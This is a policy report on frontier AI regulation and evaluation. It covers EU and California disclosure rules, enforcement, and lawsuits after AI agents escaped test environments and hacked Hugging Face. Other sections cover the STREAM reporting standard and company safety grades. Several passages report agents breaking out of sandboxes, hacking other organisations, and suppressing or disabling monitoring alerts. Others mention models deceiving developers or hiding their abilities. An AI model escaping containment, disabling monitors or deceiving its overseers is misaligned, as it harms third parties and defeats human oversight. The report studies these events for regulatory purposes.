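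A company is also exempt if it searches early but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days would count as such a search. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, though the Code does not specify how much weight to give it.

Evaluators who do take part must receive adequate access, information, time and computing power. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

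What access is "appropriate" remains unclear. The Code's glossary allows for best practice, the state of the art (which it defines as going beyond best practice) or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Evaluators can question the model, read its reasoning and test versions without safeguards | The system prompt, an outline of the training topics, a description of the safeguards and basic statements about internal tests | Best practice |
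| AL2 | They can also train the model further and see how probable it considers each possible output | Also its detailed test methods and the settings of the released product | State of the art |
| AL3 | They can also inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More innovative |

Evaluators at AL1 can try only a tiny share of the questions a user might ask, so they may miss a dangerous ability. At AL2 they can train the model further, which can bring out abilities it does not show in ordinary conversation, so passing an evaluation at this level is stronger evidence of safety. But evaluators could leak what they learn or use it to reconstruct parts of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and using legal agreements, and they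 consider AL2 clearly feasible.

Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum under the Code because it appears to match what companies already offer, except that it gives evaluators more time. This may be too lenient. Samwald and colleagues require "at least state-of-the-art" methods for bringing out a model's abilities, including in outside evaluations. If evaluators need to train a model further to meet that standard, the minimum is closer to AL2. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they know only about the access companies have made public.

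### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's new powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

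The AI Office sent its first requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of questions covered safety, independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

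By mid-October the Office had also written to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the Office considered the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed insufficient. On 6 November the Office asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon about these questions.

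The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies before the end of 2026 or in January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies. It has not announced a breach or fined anyone.

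Any case would have to settle whether the Act applies to a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If that reading prevails, the Commission can act after an unreleased model escapes, but it would still have no Model Report beforehand, when a report could help prevent the escape.

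Virkkunen has also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Code is less strict and lets a company release a model with dangerous abilities if it can justify the conclusion that its safeguards make the risk acceptable.

### Filing in confidence or publishing

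The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security laws require, and must protect confidential information in it. The company publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. California's disclosure law, by contrast, relies mainly on published reports.

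The case for confidential filing is that some of the best evidence is dangerous to publish. Charnock and colleagues warn that full test transcripts could contain information about particular pathogens or show how to get around a safeguard. Competitors could also copy training methods. A company that had to publish everything would probably write a vaguer report, so the regulator would also learn less. Confidential filing reduces the risk of leaks but does not remove it, since an office that holds such reports from many developers is an attractive target for thieves.

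The case for publishing the reports is that a regulator can miss things. If the AI Office overlooks a weak argument in a confidential report, outsiders cannot point it out. They also cannot tell whether a summary is fair to the full document. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the Office, but the public cannot judge how well the Office examines the reports.

The summer's incidents are some evidence that filing reports with the regulator is not enough. Under the Code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Public information therefore helped the regulator as well as outsiders. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents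 are doing. Neither filing with the regulator nor public reporting solves that problem.

METR's review of Anthropic's February report supports parts of both arguments. METR learned of the miscounted survey answer only through private correspondence, but readers know about it because METR could publish its criticism.

Much of the dangerous detail can therefore stay confidential if someone independent can read it and say publicly whether it supports the company's conclusion. The Code provides for the confidential part of this arrangement more fully than for the public part. Evaluators control the publication of their own findings, but their task under the Code is to test the model, not to compare the public summary with the full report. Anthropic's policy requires the company to mark what it has removed, but the Code has no such requirement. If companies marked each removal and an independent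 reader stated whether it affected the conclusion, outsiders could judge how far to trust the summary without seeing the sensitive material.

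## California's disclosure law in its first year

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new model. They must also send a state office, in confidence, their conclusions about models they use internally. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a broader bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

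### What the law requires

The law (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the incident in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

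| Duty | Who owes it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Yearly review; any material change published within 30 days, with reasons | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones only | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
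| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services or, in urgent cases, another suitable authority |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased models and how it reviews these before a release or extensive internal use. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, but the law requires it to follow its published framework. This gives legal force in California to a policy like Anthropic's, which the company wrote voluntarily. Anthropic can still rewrite the policy, as long as it publishes a justification.

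Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted original for five years.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports with directors every quarter. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group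 of protected employees. California's general whistleblower law still covers an engineer who notices a danger outside her own job, but mainly if the danger involves a legal violation.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties for breaches of the reporting rules, and only from large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company it could apply to, while EU fines can reach 3% of revenue.

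### What developers must say about outside evaluators

A large developer's framework has to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well its safeguards work. Each transparency report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The developer does not have to hire any evaluators, publish their findings or explain whether those findings influenced the release. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The EU Code normally requires both outside tests and an explanation of how they influenced the release.

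The law also does not require state approval before a model is released. The developer can publish its transparency report on the day of release, and no Californian official has to read it before customers get the model. A company may sell a model with alarming test results if it summarises them honestly and follows its own framework. A good outside score gives the developer no legal benefit.

If a developer promises in its published framework not to release any model above a certain score without extra safeguards, releasing such a model without them breaks the law. How much this binds the developer depends on how clearly it wrote the promise.

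### Trust but verify

In the law's findings, the Legislature noted that some developers' voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Ziosi and her co-authors also argue for starting with compulsory disclosure because it produces evidence that later laws can use. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

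SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue over materially false statements, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. But the law creates no power to test a model or inspect the records behind a company's summary, so the state must use its general powers of investigation to do either.

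The Carnegie report says California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover. The current test is based on computing power, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and the Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change it. The state also has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, since a vague one is hard to breach, and it needs a way to sort information about incidents by urgency. Ziosi and her co-authors conclude that California must build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

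Verification also requires people who understand the evidence, and the state is competing for them with the companies it oversees. Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles SB 53. Its author, Alex Bores, built on Wiener's bill, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that both laws combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Neither requires state approval before release. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, so New York officials will hear sooner but probably know less about the cause. New York's penalties rise to $3 million for repeat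 violations. Its law doesn't take effect until January 2027, so it has no record yet. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires outside audits.

### What developers have filed and published

Outsiders cannot tell how many reports developers have filed with the state because SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents, anonymised and combined, but the law requires no such report on the internal-use summaries. In February 2026 the office still had no official reporting system and was directing companies to contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

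The published documents are easier to judge. A system card satisfies the law if it contains the required information, so developers could keep using their existing format. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has compared these documents with OpenAI's framework and twice alleged a breach.

The first allegation came in February 2026 and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI had put the model in the high-risk category, but the Midas Project said the company did not appear to have added those safeguards before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report released with the model,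 which in effect clarified the rule while also reporting on whether the model met it. The report said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods.

In September the group also complained about GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so. Both complaints are a watchdog's allegations, not court findings. The group could make them only because OpenAI's promises were public.

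The attack on Hugging Face in July exposed a larger gap. The state said that it did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, as Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recounts. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that leads to death or injury;
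- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Agents can break into another company's servers without meeting any of these conditions. Wiener has argued that Newsom should have signed the original, broader bill.

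In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for attempts to get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a reversal by a company that once fought the law. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's Jason Kwon had earlier denied opposing SB 53, saying the company had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards.

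### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under laws older than SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law. SB 53 allows such suits because its duties add to those under other laws.

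The unfair competition claim largely concerns OpenAI's public assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. California alleges that, for weeks before the July attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The state also accuses the company of failing to follow its internal policies.

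To win its nuisance claim, California has to show that OpenAI's conduct affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI reported to his office more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state says it cannot describe most of them because OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

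California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. That penalty is far below SB 53's maximum, but SB 53 provides only for penalties when a developer breaks the reporting rules, while a court order could change how OpenAI tests its models.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office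 and would continue to do so. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators in the same week.

These measures are relevant to whether OpenAI is safer and more open now, but they are weak evidence of whether its earlier assurances were misleading, because that depends on what it knew before July. No court has ruled on either claim.

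Four days before the state sued, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

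### Should public reports be compulsory?

SB 53 only partly produces the comparable evidence that supporters expect from compulsory reports. Every large developer has to cover the same subjects at each release, so readers can see which companies used outside evaluators. But companies choose their own tests and thresholds, as they do under the EU Code, so their results are not comparable.

The accountability argument is stronger. A developer that breaks a voluntary promise risks embarrassment. SB 53 adds the risk of a penalty, both for breaking the promise and for making a misleading statement about compliance. Outsiders can do some of the checking, as the Midas Project did.

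Mandatory reporting can also protect candid companies. A developer that volunteers bad news gives critics and plaintiffs material to use against it, while a silent rival looks safer. Bonta's complaint, for instance, cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If every developer had to report such events, silent rivals would lose this advantage. SB 53 requires reports only of events that meet its narrow definitions, so a company could lawfully have kept quiet about an attack like the one in July.

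Opponents object that compliance costs will favour the largest companies. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* makes this argument about proposed federal duties, audits and embedded evaluators, all of which need legal and compliance staff. The argument is weaker against SB 53 because developers below the $500 million threshold have to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses, and larger ones can reuse their system cards.

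A more serious worry is that a company could comply by writing a vague framework, following it exactly and publishing thin summaries. The ban on misleading statements does not cover a report that is accurate but weakly argued. METR found that one chapter of Anthropic's February report did not support its conclusion, and SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to fix it. Publication at least lets readers see how little a company has said, but it does not replace a review like METR's.

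Published details might help attackers or competitors. xAI raised the concern about competitors when it sued over AB 2013, a separate California law that requires summaries of training data. It called that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026). SB 53 addresses both concerns by permitting redactions and keeping the most sensitive filings confidential, but the public has to trust the company's reasons for each redaction.

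In the same case xAI, now called SpaceXAI, argues that compulsory disclosure violates its freedom of speech. The trial court declined to suspend AB 2013, and the company appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the risk to other laws depends on how strictly the appeal court tests the state's reasons. Under the strictest test, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, reply that courts have long let governments make companies disclose basic facts about products that affect millions of people. They compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label and note that food, drug and car companies also resisted disclosure. Both work for an organisation that has filed a brief against SpaceXAI. Their comparison suits training data better than risk assessments,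 which contain a company's judgements as well as facts.

SB 53 does least to answer the objection that reporting duties can discourage companies from looking for risks. The 15-day period begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring will have less to report. The law requires a developer to describe how it assesses risks and responds to incidents, but lets the developer decide how hard to look. OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty would help, as would outside evaluators with enough access to find what the company has missed.

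### One report for several regulators

The remaining objection is that developers could face conflicting rules in different states. SB 53 cannot prevent other states from setting different requirements, but it does block new local rules on the same subject within California and lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports.

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose a single report on internal use for California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice. Developers can use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. Anthropic, for example, had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

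Under the guide, a developer would write a report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would describe the safeguards and remaining risk, and argue that the use was safe. It would assess the means, motive and opportunity for two threats: a model that acts harmfully on its own and an insider who misuses it. For a model acting on its own, for example, the developer would test its hacking ability to assess means, look for signs of deception to assess motive, and examine how well it is isolated and monitored to assess opportunity.

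Harm requires capability, motive and opportunity, so a developer could argue that a capable model with doubtful motives is safe because it has no opportunity to cause damage. That argument needs good evidence that the controls work. OpenAI also relied on an isolated environment in July, and its agents got out of it.

Maheshwari and colleagues would generally let companies focus on their most capable or most dangerous internal model. Most of the indicators could appear in a public summary, but those on insider threats would mainly go to regulators in confidence, since a disloyal employee could use them to find weak controls.

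A common report would not remove every difference between the rules. The guide treats all three sets of rules as requiring reports on internal use, although the EU Code ties its Model Report to models on the market. California's default reporting interval is three months, while the Code's limit is six. A developer that wanted one document for all its regulators would have to follow California's schedule or agree on a longer interval that still satisfied the others. It would also have to write an extra report whenever it began using a riskier model.

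## STREAM: a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests

A common report for California, New York and the EU would determine which topics a developer covers, but not how much detail it gives about each test. Two system cards can both report that a model falls below the developer's threshold for biological weapons, yet a reader may be unable to tell which model is more dangerous. One developer may have used harder questions, put more effort into elicitation, or compared its model with human experts instead of older models. STREAM, a reporting standard from August 2025, lists what a developer should disclose so that outsiders can check such a conclusion. Its first version covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks.

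### One test in two reports

OpenAI's 2025 report on o3 and Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro both include results from the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, wrote the test to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the two reports with each other and with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. DeepMind gave confidence intervals, which show how much a score might vary by chance, and OpenAI gave scores for human experts, but neither gave both.

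These omissions can change how readers interpret a result. DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. This comparison is also flawed, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

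OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same virology score, 59%, but the test format may have hidden an improvement. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. On a harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%. OpenAI did state which format it used, but it could not have told readers that it had departed from SecureBio's recommendation to use the harder version, because SecureBio published that recommendation only after the o3 report.

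A report can also come too late. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. The version of the card that Reed and colleagues assessed came out on 27 June, three months after people began using the model. STREAM would not have penalised the delay, because its criteria cover only what a report contains.

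### What a report must state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 reporting criteria in six groups. Its eight authors include staff of METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford, and they consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

| Group | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|
| Threat | Who might misuse the model and how; which scores would be strong evidence that it has or lacks the dangerous ability; a sample question and answer |
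| Construction and grading | The number and format of the questions; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how reliably |
| Elicitation | The version of the model; the safeguards active during the test; the prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Performance | Average or best scores; the statistical uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts scored, who they were and how much time they had, or why there is no such comparison and what readers can use instead |
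| Interpretation | The conclusion and the evidence for it; which results would have changed it; likely improvements in the near future; how long staff had to consider the results; any notable disagreements |

For each criterion, a report earns half a point if it meets all the minimum requirements and a full point if it also meets all or most of the additional ones. For example, reporting human experts' average score earns half a point on one of the baseline criteria. For a full point, the developer must also give the uncertainty of that average and explain any important differences between the experts' test and the model's. Graders score the first five groups of criteria separately for every test and the last group once for the whole report. They count only what the report contains, even if the missing facts are in the paper that introduced the benchmark. McCaslin and colleagues consider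 a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all the criteria.

The criteria on thresholds are the most relevant to whether a score can justify release. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a multiple-choice test on which novices score 60%. The test is easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly can't provide that help. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model can, and calls for more tests. If the developer registers this interpretation with an outsider before the test, it can't change the threshold unnoticed afterwards.

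### How published reports have scored

Reed and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark but only 8 of 22 for another. For any one test, Anthropic's Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23, and DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report at most 5 of 19. A developer that copied the best treatment of each criterion from the three reports would have at least partly met 16 of 23. Much of the improvement therefore requires only reporting practices that competitors already use.

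No report met the other seven. None included a sample question, fully described its elicitation or specified which results would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers could not tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan, which made the score hard to interpret.

All three graders had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably disagree with some of their marks. They invited the companies to object before finalizing the scores. The reports also predate the standard, so the companies could not have followed it. But Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were unusually detailed for their time. Some other companies had published no report on their leading models.

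McCaslin and colleagues think that much of STREAM would apply to other kinds of risk. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, from its February 2026 risk report, is a useful test of this. The survey was not a benchmark and did not concern biology, so the marks below apply the criteria informally, based on what METR disclosed in its review.

| Item | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat tested | Partial | Anthropic explained the danger of automated research, but not why AI research would be automated before other fields |
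| Sample question | Partial | It described the main question but left out that the improvements to the model's tools would be "modest" |
| Elicitation | Absent | METR had to ask for a description of how long each employee had used the model |
| Human baseline | Not applicable | The survey collected opinions, so there was no test for people to take |
| Capability threshold | Present | The model would have to replace an entry-level researcher |
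| Result | Partial | Anthropic summarised the answers but counted a missing one as a "no" |
| Uncertainty about the result | Absent | The report did not disclose that an answer was missing |
| Link to the conclusion | Present | Anthropic argued from the model's limits to a very low risk |

A more complete report would have exposed the missing answer without METR's help, but it would not have made the survey's broad answer options more informative.

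### Audit cards and evaluation cards

STREAM mostly concerns the test itself. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators also report who they are, how the developer chose and paid them, what access and time they had, and who reviewed their work. It grades 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outsiders, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.86. Only seven reports specified the evaluators' access or resources. Only three gave any details about selection, contracts or conflicts of interest, and those mostly described the people hired for human comparisons rather than the evaluators. Only 2 of 21 governance frameworks called for disclosure of access and resources. Like STREAM, an audit card measures openness, so evaluators can earn full marks for explaining that nobody reviewed their work. But readers will trust a low score less if they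 know that the evaluator had one week and tested the model with its safeguards on.

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid giving developers another form to fill in. Their tool, described in *Evaluation Cards*, gathers existing results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and flags what is missing. For 96.5% of the results, nobody had published all the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. When developers and outsiders had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers disclosed less. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% limit in 94 of 181 cases, though Ghosh and colleagues do not adjust this limit for chance variation. The tool gives no grades and sets no pass mark. It covers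 AI benchmarks in general, so these figures show how rarely anyone can check a published score, but not how well companies report biological tests.

### Standardising the report or the test

STREAM standardises what developers report about a test but lets them design the test themselves. A company can earn full marks with a bad test, as long as it discloses enough for readers to notice the faults. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. A company rating that included STREAM scores would reward disclosure rather than good testing. The EU's Code of Practice likewise specifies the topics a Model Report must cover but not the tests behind it.

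Common tests would make comparison much easier. If OpenAI and DeepMind had used the same version of the virology questions, with the same tools and number of attempts, readers could have compared the two scores directly. With a standard report alone, readers would learn why the scores are not comparable and could avoid a mistaken comparison, but they still wouldn't know which model is more capable.

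But a required test is hard to replace once companies and regulators depend on it. A regulator that had chosen the single-answer virology test in April 2025 would have recorded no progress between o1 and o3. McCaslin and colleagues also cite evidence that multiple-choice scores can be a poor guide to how models do on open-ended questions, and note that models score close to the maximum on many biological benchmarks, so those tests now reveal little. Developers would also have a reason to train for a fixed test and little reason to spend money on a better one.

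A standard report can also become a formality, because developers might write something under every heading without telling readers much. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking specific questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, instead of asking generally how the developer made the test. They think a few sentences would satisfy many of the criteria. Staufer and colleagues worry more about the burden, because evaluators are often short of time and more reporting could leave them less time for testing.

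On balance, the case for standardising reports is stronger than the case for standardising tests, because an unnecessary disclosure takes a developer some effort, while an obsolete test can make a dangerous model look safe. Developers could still run a few common tests alongside newer ones so that readers can follow a trend, provided that someone decides in advance when to retire each test. Audit cards include a place for the conditions under which a result goes out of date, but none of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined stated any.

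### Keeping dangerous details out

Under STREAM, a developer can avoid helping attackers by blacking out the pathogen and method in a sample question, as long as readers can still see how difficult the task is. If an answer would reveal too much, the developer can give the details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Graders then do not penalise the omission.

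The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) divides the same kind of information among three audiences. The public gets the main findings, public benchmark scores and the study's limitations. Trusted networks also see fully specified threats and detailed methods, while specific weaknesses in a model and private datasets remain confidential. This division conflicts with STREAM's call for detailed descriptions of elicitation. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have left these details out of their reports because the information has commercial value or could help attackers.

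The Forum also allows some items, including sample tasks and the main findings, to move to a different tier depending on the results. This makes sense when a test uncovers a real route to a weapon. But the public may then learn least about the most worrying results, and a developer could use the same reason to hide an embarrassing one. As with other redactions, a statement from an outsider who has seen the withheld material can guard against this, and it is more credible if the outsider can publish independently of the developer. SecureBio has done this for some of its pre-release assessments, including one of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

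## Grades for AI companies: the AI Safety Index and similar ratings

STREAM measures how fully a developer reports one kind of test. Other ratings cover whole companies or their policies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gives companies letter grades for safety. Researchers at Stanford score companies' openness, and SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, scores their safety frameworks. All three ratings depend mainly on what companies choose to disclose.

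### How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into a grade

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies. It has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. One indicator is whether outside testers get meaningful access to a model before release. The existential safety domain concerns a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

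The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from system cards, company policies, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions on matters companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblowing rules and the risks of internal deployment. This year they asked whether outside evaluators had financial or governance ties to the company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

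Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew well. They had grading scales but no fixed weights, so each expert decided how much each indicator counted. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and so on), averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

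Each domain counts for a sixth of the total score, however many indicators it contains. Governance has four indicators and information sharing has ten, so on average a governance indicator has two and a half times the influence of an information sharing indicator. The choice of domains also affects the score. Anthropic's overall score is 2.66, a C+, and its weakest domain is existential safety, with a D+. Without that domain, its average would be about 2.9, a B-.

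### The grades of July 2026

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
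| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

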